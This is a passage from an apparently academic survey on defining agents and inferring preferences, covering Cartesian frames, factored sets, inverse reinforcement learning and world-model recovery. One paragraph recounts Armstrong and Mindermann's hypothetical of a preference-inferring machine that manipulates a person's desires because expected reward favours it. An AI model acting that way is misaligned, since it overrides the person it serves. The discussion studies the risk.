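In one experiment, agents chose between two slot machines whose odds could change every round. The first paid out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always played the second, which guaranteed an average of at least 0.4. It did better in the worst case than Bayesian agents that were certain of one extreme combination of odds. The comparison is rather weak because, as Aryal and colleagues point out, a Bayesian agent that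 considered all the allowed odds equally likely would also have played the second machine.

Another test used Newcomb's problem, with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one if the predictor expected one-boxing. Taking one box is better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched from two boxes to one at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. An evidential agent would also take one box when the predictor is accurate.

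The most informative experiment used two machines that paid out with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In some worlds, the better machine was also a trap that occasionally cost the player 1,000. The Bayesian agents assigned probabilities both to which machine was better and to whether there was a trap, while the infra-Bayesian agent assigned them only to which machine was better. The results below are for Bayesian agents that always chose the machine with the higher expected reward.

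| Worlds with a trap | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than a Bayesian agent with badly wrong expectations, but no better than one with correct expectations. In the mostly safe worlds, its median regret was about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's. Each round on the worse machine adds 0.4 to regret, and the figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds, so the agent seems to have played the worse machine in about 99 of them. After working out which machine was better, it avoided that machine in case it was the trap.

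These experiments test worst-case choice and a simple form of infra-Bayesian updating. They do not test how the agent copes with a world too complicated for it to represent, since its hypotheses always covered the true odds and the possible traps. They also do not test planning over several steps, since none of the agent's choices affected which situation it would face next. Nor do they test physicalism, since the agent did not have to find its own program in a universe, nobody calculated a bridge transform or an agency score, and there were no precursors to identify.

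## Whether an agent has one correct boundary

Two robots running the same program are one agent in two places under Kosoy and Appel's theory, but two agents under a theory based on physical boundaries. One answer may be wrong, or both may be acceptable ways of dividing the same world. To compare them, we need a way to describe several boundaries at once.

### One world, many frames

In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) define a Cartesian frame as a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that takes one of each and returns a possible world. In each frame, the agent is still separate from its environment, but a modeller can define many different frames over the same set of possible worlds.

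In an earlier talk, also called *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant (2020) writes a frame as a matrix, with the agent's options as rows and the environment's as columns. The talk uses an umbrella as the example.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |
| Leave it | no umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
| Take it only if it rains | umbrella, rain | no umbrella, sun |
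| Take it only if it is sunny | no umbrella, rain | umbrella, sun |

A walker who does not know the weather has only the first two rows. An event is a set of possible worlds, and the agent can ensure an event if every world in some row belongs to it. This walker can ensure that she has the umbrella, that she does not have it, and anything that follows from either, such as "she has the umbrella or it rains". She controls an event if she can both ensure it and prevent it, so she controls only whether she has the umbrella.

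An agent observes an event if it can make any of its choices depend on that event. More exactly, for any two options a and b, the agent must also have an option that gives the result of a if the event happens and the result of b if it does not. The walker does not observe rain when she has only two rows. If she looks out of the window first, she has all four rows and observes it. She then also controls whether her umbrella matches the weather.

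Garrabrant proves that an agent never observes an event it controls, as long as the environment has at least one option. The reason is that an agent cannot make its choice depend on something that the same choice determines. Suppose that in some column, option a makes the event happen and option b prevents it. If the agent observed the event, it would have an option that copies b if the event happens and a if it does not. In that column, the event would then happen exactly when it did not, which is a contradiction.

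Redrawing the boundary changes what the agent controls and observes. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's original post on the theory, gives two extreme cases. If the agent includes both the walker and the weather, it has four options and its environment has only one. The agent then controls everything that can vary and observes none of it. If the environment includes both, the agent has only one option. It controls nothing but observes everything, in the weak sense that someone with one option can follow any instruction of the form "if it rains do this, otherwise do that".

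The theory can also describe how one agent is part of another. Suppose that on a cold night a room gets warm only if the heater is on and the window is shut. A household that controls both can ensure a warm room or prevent one. If we draw the boundary around the thermostat alone, the window becomes part of the environment, and the thermostat is a subagent of the household. It can still prevent a warm room by keeping the heater off, but it cannot ensure one.

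An agent that commits itself to fewer options also becomes a subagent of its earlier self. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, a driver values the seaside road at 1, 5 or 7 depending on the weather, the highway at 5 and a country road at 6. She can ensure a 6, but only a 5 if she rules out the country road. They prove that every subagent results from a commitment followed by moving part of the agent into the environment, though either step may change nothing.

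Frames can also differ in how much detail they include. Suppose someone can ask for chocolate or not. If she asks and the kitchen has chocolate, she gets it. Otherwise she gets the fruit in the kitchen, which is either an apple or an orange. The frame has four columns, one for each fruit with or without chocolate in the kitchen. If the worlds differ only in how much she enjoys the snack, and she likes both fruits equally, the four columns reduce to two, one with chocolate and one without.

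Some differences between boundaries matter little in this theory. For example, we don't need to decide whether a speaker's output is the movement of her mouth or the words she says, because she can ensure both. But the theory doesn't tell us which things are really agents. It assumes that the agent can choose freely among its options, and swapping the rows (the agent's options) with the columns (the environment's) gives a frame in which the weather chooses between rain and sun.

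*Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (Garrabrant, 2021) extends this work to worlds that can have more than two parts. A factored set is a set of worlds with a list of questions, called factors, such that every combination of answers fits exactly one world. "Does she have the umbrella?" and "Is it raining?" are factors of the four umbrella worlds. A frame is in effect a factored set with two factors and a label that identifies one as the agent. The history of a question is the smallest set of factors that settles its answer, and one question comes before another if its history is a proper subset of the other's. This gives the theory a notion of time, which Cartesian frames mostly lack. The theory also has a stricter definition of observation, in which an agent observes an event only if its choice cannot affect whether the event happens, and affects nothing the agent cares about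 if the event does not happen. In counterfactual mugging, an agent that sees heads has not observed heads in this sense, because its willingness to pay also affects what it wins on tails.

### Four choices before anyone finds an agent

Abel and colleagues argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can identify an agent without making such choices first. They divide Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions for agency into four: having a boundary, being the source of one's actions, having a goal, and adapting in pursuit of that goal. Each condition requires a prior choice, and the four choices together make up a reference frame.

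An example from the physicist Niels Bohr, of a person holding a stick, illustrates how an agent's boundary can vary. If she is feeling her way across a dark room, she senses the floor at the tip of the stick, so the stick works as part of her. If she is examining the stick, it is part of her environment. A thermostat's boundary can likewise include the heater or leave it out.

The source of an action depends on which causal variables the observer includes. A wall hit by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own collapse, but that is clear only if the variables include the ball. Similarly, a thermostat seems to be the source of the heating only if the variables leave out its designers.

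An observer needs a principle for excluding empty goals when deciding whether a system has a goal. One such empty goal is a rock's goal of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. The observer also needs a standard for judging whether a system adapts. Abel and colleagues quote the engineer Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something.

These examples are good evidence that judgments about agency depend on prior choices. Abel and colleagues also call those choices arbitrary, which is a stronger claim. They argue for it philosophically, without a proof or a mathematical definition of a reference frame.

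### How the boundary changes the best policy

A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before using it. We can count the shrinking as part of the agent or the environment. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the program behaves identically either way, but the policy we call optimal may differ.

In a simplified version of one of Jiang's examples, a player can pull a lever that raises the chance of a prize landing in box A, instead of box B, from 0.5 to 0.9. She then opens one box. The computer's memory records where the prize landed, but the screen does not show it. If we draw the boundary so that the agent can read the memory, an optimal policy opens the right box every time and doesn't need the lever. If the agent sees only the screen, the optimal policy is to pull the lever and open box A, which wins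 nine times in ten. A learner that sees only the screen could study the first policy forever without finding out that the lever is useful.

The boundary also affects what theorists can prove about a program. In another of Jiang's examples, two situations are equally likely, and the program's only action earns 1 in the first and 0 in the second, so it earns 0.5 on average wherever the boundary is drawn. The program predicts a reward of 0.5 in both situations. If the agent's observations don't distinguish the situations, that prediction is right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If they do distinguish them, the prediction is wrong both times, and an extension of the theorem that allows for such errors guarantees only −0.5, which is useless because rewards are never negative.

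Jiang observes that the expected reward of a fixed policy, from given starting conditions, is the same wherever we draw the boundary, since anyone can estimate it by running the policy repeatedly. Whether the policy is optimal does depend on the boundary, because an optimal policy must do at least as well as every alternative, and the boundary determines what the alternatives are.

### Playing against an exact copy

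The boundary can also change what an agent should do. Suppose two robots run the same program with the same inputs, and each must cooperate or defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Each cares only about its own payoff. If "I" means one robot, the other robot's choice belongs to the environment:

| My choice | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

Defecting earns 1 more in both columns. If "I" means every instance of the program, the environment has nothing left to choose:

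| The program's choice | Payoff to each robot |
|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 |
| Defect | 1 |

Now cooperating is better. Functional decision theory in effect uses the second table.

Under the definitions of Garrabrant and colleagues, the two boundaries differ over which worlds are possible. A team that picks each robot's move separately has four options. A single robot is a subagent of this team, with its partner moved into the environment. The program is also a subagent of the team, one that has committed to matching moves. But neither the robot nor the program is a subagent of the other, because the single robot's frame includes worlds in which only one robot defects, which the program's frame excludes. Choosing between the boundaries therefore also means deciding whether those worlds count as possible, which is again the problem of logical counterfactuals.

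Garrabrant favours something like the wider boundary. In an interview, *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (Filan, 2021), he treats the choice in Newcomb's problem as a single variable that determines both the forecast and what the agent does. He also thinks that if two variables are exact copies, it makes no sense to ask which of them a third variable depends on. This seems right as long as the copies always match, but if someone grabbed one robot's arm and forced it to defect, it would matter which robot the payoffs depended on.

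There are two complications. First, an agent can care about payoffs that fall outside the boundary around its choices. If each robot cared about the total payoff, cooperating would raise that total by 1 whatever the other robot did, so cooperation would be the better choice even with the boundary drawn around a single robot. Second, an evidential decision theorist can cooperate without redrawing the boundary. If the other robot makes the same choice with probability r, she values cooperating at 2r and defecting at 3(1 − r) + r = 3 − 2r, so she cooperates whenever r is above 0.75. This is an advantage when the other robot is similar but not identical, since a boundary must put it either inside or outside.

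### Relative does not mean arbitrary

Some writers object to frame-dependence. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that it would make agency a property of a perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) repeats the regress argument of Barandiaran and colleagues against boundaries that depend on an outside agent.

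Agency could still be relative to a frame despite both objections. A train may be moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track and not at all relative to its seated passengers, and neither speed depends on anyone's opinion. A frame also doesn't need an agent to create it. The division between a bacterium and the surrounding water existed long before anyone described it.

The same comparison is evidence that the choice is not arbitrary. We could draw a boundary around a thermostat's sensor and the nearest sofa cushion, but the cushion would need its own description and would not help us predict the heater. With a boundary around the sensor, rule and heater, we could predict every output with one short rule. Abel and colleagues mention Dennett's test of usefulness as a possible way to choose a frame, though they think it is unclear which principles are defensible.

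*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* does not favour either of two descriptions of the walker, one in which her basic choice is whether to take the umbrella and one in which it is whether to match the weather. Finite factored sets suggest how data could help decide between them. Suppose she takes the umbrella on 30 per cent of days, wet or dry. Taking the umbrella is then independent of the rain, but matching the weather is not, because she matches it on 30 per cent of wet days and 70 per cent of dry ones. The first description is therefore more basic. If she instead matches the weather on 90 per cent of days, wet or dry, then matching is independent of the rain and taking the umbrella is not, so the second description is more basic. Garrabrant's method would then also let us infer that the rain comes before the umbrella.

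Garrabrant makes the same point with a symbol's colour and number, which seem more natural concepts than the philosopher Nelson Goodman's artificial mixtures of two properties. However, if all four umbrella worlds are equally likely, then any two of the three variables (the umbrella, the rain and whether they match) are independent, so the data give no reason to prefer any of them. Garrabrant acknowledges that the theory has no reasonable way to handle this case.

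Once we have fixed the variables, experiments can answer many of the remaining questions. For example, we can force the heater on and see whether the room warms. Two experimenters who apply Kenton and colleagues' discovery algorithm to the same variables should find the same agents, provided its assumptions hold. If they choose different variables, their answers may still be compatible, as with the thermometer and its designer.

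The two robots are a harder case, because people who disagree about them can accept all the same causal facts. They can agree that holding one robot's arm leaves the other free to move, and that editing the program before anyone copies it changes both robots. They disagree about which of these interventions is the better model of a choice.

A formal theory of frame choice would first have to define a reference frame exactly, without using the notions of agent and goal, which the theory is supposed to explain. It would need rules for translating conclusions from one frame to another, some of which Cartesian frames already provide. It would also have to identify the conclusions that hold in every acceptable frame, as Jiang did for the expected reward of a fixed policy. Finally, it would need to score frames, perhaps by how well they predict a system per bit of description. If one frame always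 scored far above the rest, an agent would have one correct boundary. If several frames tied but implied the same choices for the agent, picking between them would matter no more than picking between Celsius and Fahrenheit. To make their case, relativists would need to find tied frames that imply opposite choices.

A score based on prediction would probably be highest for a single boundary around both robots, since one description of the program covers them both. A causal decision theorist could accept that this boundary gives an onlooker the best description and still deny that either robot chooses for the other. The theory would therefore also need an argument that an agent should make its decisions using the frame that best predicts it.

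## Why behaviour alone does not fix preferences

Suppose an observer has settled on a boundary and knows the agent's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. She still has to work out what the agent wants. Computer scientists call this problem inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy from a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each state of the environment. Here the observer knows the policy and looks for the reward function. The reward function determines a utility function, because a history's utility is the total reward along it, usually with later rewards given less weight.

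*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, was one of the first papers on inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ng and Russell assumed that the agent behaves optimally, but still found that many reward functions make the same policy optimal. In the extreme case, the reward is always zero, so every policy earns the same reward and is therefore optimal.

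Ng and Russell suggested picking the reward function under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rules out a reward of zero everywhere, but a person's real preferences may favour her behaviour only slightly. Someone who always buys coffee at the nearer of two cafés may hardly care which one she visits.

### Rewards that cancel out

Some reward functions differ a great deal and still lead to the same behaviour. Let γ be the discount factor, so that a reward one step away counts for γ times as much as a reward now. Take any function Φ that gives a number for each state, and change the reward for action a in state s to

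r′(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · E[Φ(next state)] − Φ(s).

For example, let γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 everywhere else. A mouse then gets an extra reward of 9 for moving into the kitchen and loses 10 at the next step. Because the loss comes one step later, it is discounted to 9 and cancels the gain. The mouse therefore behaves exactly as it would if it didn't care about kitchens, even though it enjoys entering them and hates being in them.

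*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) presents a theorem that this is the only ambiguity for a certain kind of noisy agent, which chooses better actions more often but not always. The noise helps the observer because it shows how much better one action is than another, whereas an agent that always went left would reveal only that left is better. For example, if the odds of each action depend exponentially on its value, an agent that goes left 73 per cent of the time and right 27 per cent of the time values left about 1 more than right. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to infinite sets of states and actions, and adds that behaviour does not determine the rewards in situations the agent never reaches.

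An observer can remove most of this ambiguity by watching the agent in more than one setting. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that for noisy agents of this kind, observations under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determine the reward function up to a constant. With a discount factor of 0.5, the coming loss of 10 would count as only 5. The kitchen-loving mouse would then gain 4 by going in and would start to visit, but the indifferent mouse would not. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not different enough for this method if adjusting the reward by one function Φ in the first gives the same result as adjusting it by another function in the second.

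Changing only a mouse's patience is hard, so moving the kitchen is probably the more practical experiment. The observer may not need the exact reward function. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that if the environments respond to actions in sufficiently independent ways, the observer's inferences will carry over to new environments even though some ambiguity remains.

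### A planner and a reward

The results so far assume that the observer knows how the agent turns its preferences into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person as a pair made up of a reward function and a planner. The planner maps any reward function to a policy, so it contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair fits her if applying its planner to its reward function gives the policy she actually follows.

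Suppose Alice plays a simple form of poker in which she can only call or fold. She calls with a strong hand and folds with a weak one. All of these pairs fit her:

| Description of Alice | Strong hand: call / fold | Weak hand: call / fold | What the planner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants money, rational | 50 / 0 | −50 / 0 | Picks the highest reward |
| Wants to lose money, always gets it wrong | −50 / 0 | 50 / 0 | Picks the lowest reward |
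| Perfectly rational | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the highest reward |
| Perfectly anti-rational | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Picks the lowest reward |
| Indifferent | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Ignores the reward and plays as Alice does |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the bottom three pairs degenerate. Anyone who knows a policy can construct them from it without learning anything else about the person. Every reward function fits every policy, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy. Watching Alice in more situations does not rule these pairs out, since they can be constructed even from a policy that covers every situation.

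Preferring the simplest pair of planner and reward function that fits the behaviour doesn't exclude the degenerate pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this for description complexity, which measures a pair's simplicity by the length of its shortest description.

1. Applying that pair's planner to its reward function produces the policy. A program for the policy therefore needs at most n bits and a few more for the instruction to apply one to the other.
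2. A few more bits turn the policy into the perfectly rational pair. Its reward function is "1 if this is what the policy does, otherwise 0", and its planner is "pick the action with the highest reward". The other two degenerate pairs are just as easy to build.
3. Each degenerate pair therefore takes at most n + c bits, where c is the cost of these extra instructions and does not depend on how complicated the person is.
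4. No pair that fits is shorter than n bits, so all three degenerate pairs are within c bits of the minimum.

The size of c depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable one, in which instructions like these are short.

When Orseau and colleagues compared goals with simple rules as explanations of behaviour, a long invented goal had no advantage over a direct description of the behaviour. In Armstrong and Mindermann's comparison, such a goal has almost no disadvantage either, because any planner and reward function that together fit the behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it.

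Simplicity also fails to distinguish a reward function from its negative. A planner that minimises reward is about as short as one that maximises it, so "wants money" and "wants to lose money but always gets it wrong" are about equally simple explanations of the same behaviour. MEG does not distinguish a reward function from its negative either.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity favours the degenerate pairs over the one that most people would consider reasonable. A reasonable pair has to specify how strong each bias is. For instance, in one experiment the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, both across and within cultures, about what counts as a mistake, so a reasonable pair would contain information about whoever judged it reasonable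 as well as about the person it describes. These are plausible reasons to think that a reasonable pair is much longer than n bits, but nobody can prove this without first defining "reasonable".

Other measures of simplicity do no better. Penalising computing time makes little difference, because the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy. Limiting only the reward function's complexity favours the indifferent pair, whose reward function is zero. Kosoy's agency score avoids the degenerate pairs, but only by also requiring the agent to achieve its goal better than most random policies would, which amounts to assuming that the agent is fairly competent.

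Because of this ambiguity, someone who wants to help Alice could serve her badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and others, which implies that whatever a helper does, the helper's regret is at least half the maximum possible under some reward function that fits Alice's behaviour.

### Wrong assumptions about rationality

An observer therefore has to assume something about the planner, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward will be too. Suppose Alice gets angry after a big loss and calls with weak hands three times out of four. An observer who assumes she is a noisy but otherwise rational player will conclude that in this mood she values calling log 3 (about 1.1) more than folding. Observing more hands will reduce the random error in that estimate, but not any error caused by the assumption.

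An observer also cannot tell from the data whether their model of how the agent chooses is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the standard noisy model can fit any policy that gives every action a nonzero probability. If the model is wrong, it still yields a definite reward function, which may not be the agent's. Several papers by Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate, including *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), study how much error a wrong model can cause.

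Armstrong and Mindermann describe a worse consequence for a machine that acts on what it infers. If a manipulative advert makes Alice buy something, her behaviour is consistent both with her wanting it and with the advert overriding what she wants. Suppose the machine can achieve 10 units of reward by leaving her alone. Manipulating her into wanting something very easy to provide achieves 2,000 units if her new desire counts and nothing if it doesn't. With a credence of only 1 per cent that the desire counts, manipulation has an expected reward of 20 units, so the machine will manipulate her.

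Even when someone makes no mistakes, her behaviour may not reveal her preferences. In another of their examples, Alice holds a full house and Bob can beat her only with one unlikely hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want the money and think she will probably win, given the cards. Or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win, and think he will probably win because he is so confident. These desires are opposites, but calling is rational in both cases, given what she believes.

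Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that the algorithm Alice uses might show what she prefers. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. But an observer must establish that the quantity labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance, which is harder in a brain than in a program with helpful labels.

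In ordinary life we would watch how she plays when she knows what Bob is holding. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that we could interpret this only because we already share many assumptions about what people want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone cannot supply them. A workable set may exist, since people often agree about one another's preferences, and the theorem does not show that such assumptions are hard to find.

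### What an observer actually sees

Inverse reinforcement learning usually requires the observer to know how the environment would respond to every action. Someone who only watches an agent does not know this, because they see only the joint process, which is the stream of actions and observations that the agent and environment produce together. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* describes this joint process as well as the separate channels for the agent and the environment.

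The difference can be very large. In the paper's main example, the environment contains a hidden bit. The action "reset" sets the bit by tossing a fair coin, and "hold" leaves it alone. After each action, a sensor reports the bit, and we can suppose it is wrong one time in ten. If the agent keeps holding and the sensor keeps reporting 1, the odds that the bit is 1 rise from 9:1 to 81:1 to 729:1, and so on. Each of these odds gives a slightly different prediction for the next report. Two histories share a predictive state only if they lead to the same predictions, so an observer would need to distinguish infinitely many predictive states to predict the environment under any sequence of actions.

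Suppose this environment is connected to a simple controller that resets, holds once, holds a second time only if the sensor has just reported 1, and then starts again. The controller has three predictive states. Because it never holds more than twice in a row, the odds never build up, and the joint process has only five predictive states. A model of the environment that covers only the actions the controller takes needs six states, those five plus one to represent an action that the controller does not take at that point. The environment therefore looks finite to anyone who watches it under this controller, even though it is infinite.

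A choice reveals a preference only by comparison with the alternatives. The controller never holds three times in a row, so its record doesn't show what would happen if it did. A third hold might do nothing, yield an enormous reward, or destroy the device. Stopping at two would be harmless in the first environment, foolish in the second and wise in the third, but the record would be the same in all three.

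The controller's policy is easier to learn here, because every sequence of sensor reports can occur and a patient observer will eventually see the controller's response to each. In other environments, part of the policy remains unknown as well, because the observations that would reveal it never occur.

### What competence reveals

If the observer knows the agent's goal, behaviour can reveal much about what the agent has learned. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent that chooses well after many different changes to its environment must have learned a causal model of it.

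Richens and Everitt's method finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. The walker from the umbrella problem takes her umbrella if the chance of rain is above 0.3. Suppose an experimenter makes it rain with probability q, otherwise leaves the weather alone, and tells her q. If she starts taking the umbrella once q passes 1/8, the total chance of rain at that point must be 0.3. The natural chance of rain, p, then satisfies 1/8 + (7/8) · p = 0.3, so p is 0.2. With enough such experiments, Richens and Everitt can recover every causal relation among the variables that affect the agent's utility, including variables it cannot observe.

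The theorem has demanding conditions. The agent must cope with changes to every variable and with random mixtures of those changes. Its best choice must depend on what the environment is like. Its decision must not affect the part of the environment that matters to it, just as the umbrella doesn't affect the rain. Richens and Everitt expect they could drop this last condition. They also assume that the observer knows the utility function. If the agent falls slightly short of the best possible performance, the errors in the recovered model are roughly proportional to the shortfall.

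Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a similar result for agents whose actions do change the environment. Their agent receives a goal as an input, and the goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals. Suppose a robot on an icy floor has to choose between two goals: to try to step right 100 times and slip at most k times, or to try 100 times and slip more than k times. If it slips a quarter of the time, a competent robot will switch from the second goal to the first when k reaches about 25, so its choices reveal how slippery the ice is. In general, if P is the true probability of a transition and the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent is at most δ, the error in the recovered probability is at most

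√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With P = 0.25 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.065 for n = 101 and 0.020 for n = 1,001. The environment must have finitely many states, all visible to the agent and all reachable from one another, and its probabilities must not change over time. The agent must also be able to pursue goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is good only at bringing about immediate results, it may be impossible to learn anything about these probabilities from its policy.

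A further experiment tested the method on agents that did not meet the theorem's assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent failed completely at some goals. The average error in the recovered model was still low, and it fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) assumes only that the agent performs well on average. The agent may act partly at random and see only part of its environment, a case that *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also addresses. Nayebi has the agent bet on whether something will happen after a given series of actions. If the true probability is 0.8, an agent that bets the wrong way a fraction w of the time wins with probability 0.8 − 0.6w, which is a proportional loss of 0.75w. A loss of 3 per cent therefore means it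 bets wrongly only 4 per cent of the time.

A successful agent therefore needs a memory, because if two histories end in the same observation but call for opposite bets, an agent that cannot tell them apart must lose one of the bets. A simple bet reveals little about the agent's probability estimate, though, since the same bet is right whether the probability is 0.6 or 0.9. Nayebi recovers the estimate by having the agent choose between the bet and lotteries with known odds. Even a perfect model of each action's outcomes does not determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion.

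### Why a world-model is not a utility function

All these theorems assume that the observer already knows the agent's goal. Richens and colleagues compare their result with two older problems. Planning finds a policy from a world-model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the goal from a world-model and a policy. Their result recovers the world-model from a policy and a goal. An observer who has only the policy lacks both the goal and the world-model.

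In the umbrella experiment, the experimenter could calculate that the chance of rain was 0.2 only because she knew the walker's threshold was 0.3. A natural chance of 0.3 and a threshold of about 0.39 would have produced the same switch. The experimenter could find the threshold by taking full control of the weather and raising the chance of rain until the walker switched. If the walker is rational, this would reveal the walker's relative utilities. But a walker with the opposite preferences who always picked what she liked least would switch at the same point, so Armstrong and Mindermann's problem remains even when the experimenter fully controls the weather.

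Knowing an agent's world-model also does little to narrow down its goal. Richens and Everitt prove that an accurate causal model is enough to find good policies for any utility function over the same variables, so agents with very different goals could use the same model. An agent that achieves whatever goal it is given may have an excellent world-model, but that model does not tell us what the agent would do if nobody gave it a goal.

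Knowing an agent's beliefs can still help us infer its preferences once we assume it is rational. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent's choices are nearly optimal by its own model of the world, their method recovers that model, whether or not it is accurate. If Alice also bet on side questions about Bob's cards, and did so to win rather than to impress him, we could learn from those bets whether she expected to win the hand. We would then know whether she called to win money or to impress him.

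## Which definitions can recover preferences

An observer who wants to know a mouse's preferences must do more than find a utility function. She also has to decide which part of the world the mouse is, and what to conclude if her best theory of the world doesn't mention cheese. A definition of an agent that could do all of this for her would meet five requirements:

1. Locate the agent. Given a description of the room, the definition picks out the mouse.
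2. Fix the interface. It settles whether the mouse's actions are muscle movements or choices of route, and whether the mouse observes cheese or only a smell.
3. Cover cases that nobody has observed, such as what the mouse would do if a cat sat between it and the cheese.
4. Choose among utility functions that fit equally well. The mouse may want cheese or a full stomach, or it may want to starve and be very bad at it.
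5. Express the result in terms that survive a change of world-model. If the observer comes to describe the room as particles, she can still work out which arrangements of particles the mouse would prefer.

In the table below, "assumed" means that whoever applies the definition has to supply the answer.

| Definition | Locates the agent | Fixes the interface | Covers unobserved cases | Chooses among utility functions | Survives a new world-model |
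|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage's axioms | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Yes | No |
| Goal scores, such as MEG | Assumed | Assumed | Partly | Partly | No |
| Consistent interpretations | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | No | No |
| Causal discovery | Yes | Partly | Yes, by experiment | Partly | No |
| Physical boundaries | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| Cartesian frames | Assumed | Assumed | No | No | No |
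| Reflective oracles, logical induction | Assumed | Assumed | Only for a known goal | No | No |
| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Yes, in theory | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |

Savage's theorem singles out one utility function, but it starts from the agent's preferences between all acts, which are most of what the observer wanted to find out. The "yes" for Savage may therefore look generous.

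Consistent interpretations get a "no" in the same column because they depend on a prior theory of rationality. McGregor and colleagues define an "as-if agent" relative to such a theory and a set of cognitive parameters. An observer with a different theory could attribute a different goal to the same behaviour, and the definition doesn't rank the theories.

Causal discovery finds the variable that a mouse cares about, but it needs interventions and does not show whether the mouse likes or dislikes that variable. A mouse that fears cheese and a mouse that likes it would both change their rules whenever the cheese moved, so the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues would draw the same arrows for both. The experimenter could see which way each mouse ran, but to conclude that one of them likes cheese, she has to assume that mice run towards what they like.

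Cartesian frames can relate coarse and detailed descriptions of one world, but they translate only what an agent can ensure. They don't earn a "partly" in the last column because they include no goal to translate. Reflective oracles and logical inductors help predict an agent whose goal the modeller already knows.

Physicalism comes closest to meeting the whole list, although nobody has used it to infer the goal of a real system. It arguably deserves a "yes" for unobserved cases, because a program has an output for every input, but the right program is hard to find. *PreDCA* selects the candidate with the highest agency score, which fills every gap in the record of a person's actions with competent behaviour. If a woman has never been in a fire, the chosen program would have her walk calmly to the nearest exit, even if she would really panic. That may do no harm when her goal is obvious,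 but otherwise the AI has to guess the goal and the missing behaviour together.

### Does the complexity penalty work?

Kosoy gives a candidate utility function a higher score when a random policy is less likely to do as well by it as the agent does. This rarity is measured in bits, and the number of bits needed to describe the function is subtracted as a penalty. *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* (Soto, 2022) illustrates the penalty with Alice, who takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket. "Pick red things" is a more natural account of her goal than a list of the four items in order.

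Suppose the basket holds 16 items, only the four Alice picked are red, and random policies pick each item with equal probability. A random policy picks the four red items in some order 1 time in 1,820 (10.8 bits). If "pick red things" takes 5 bits to state, it scores 10.8 − 5 = 5.8. A random policy matches Alice's exact sequence 1 time in 43,680 (15.4 bits), but that sequence also takes about 15.4 bits to state, so it scores about zero.

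The score also rules out the degenerate solutions of Armstrong and Mindermann. A reward for doing exactly what Alice does is equivalent to the list again. If she is indifferent to everything, every random policy does as well as she does, so the score is at most zero. The score is also at most zero for a goal that she reliably fails to achieve.

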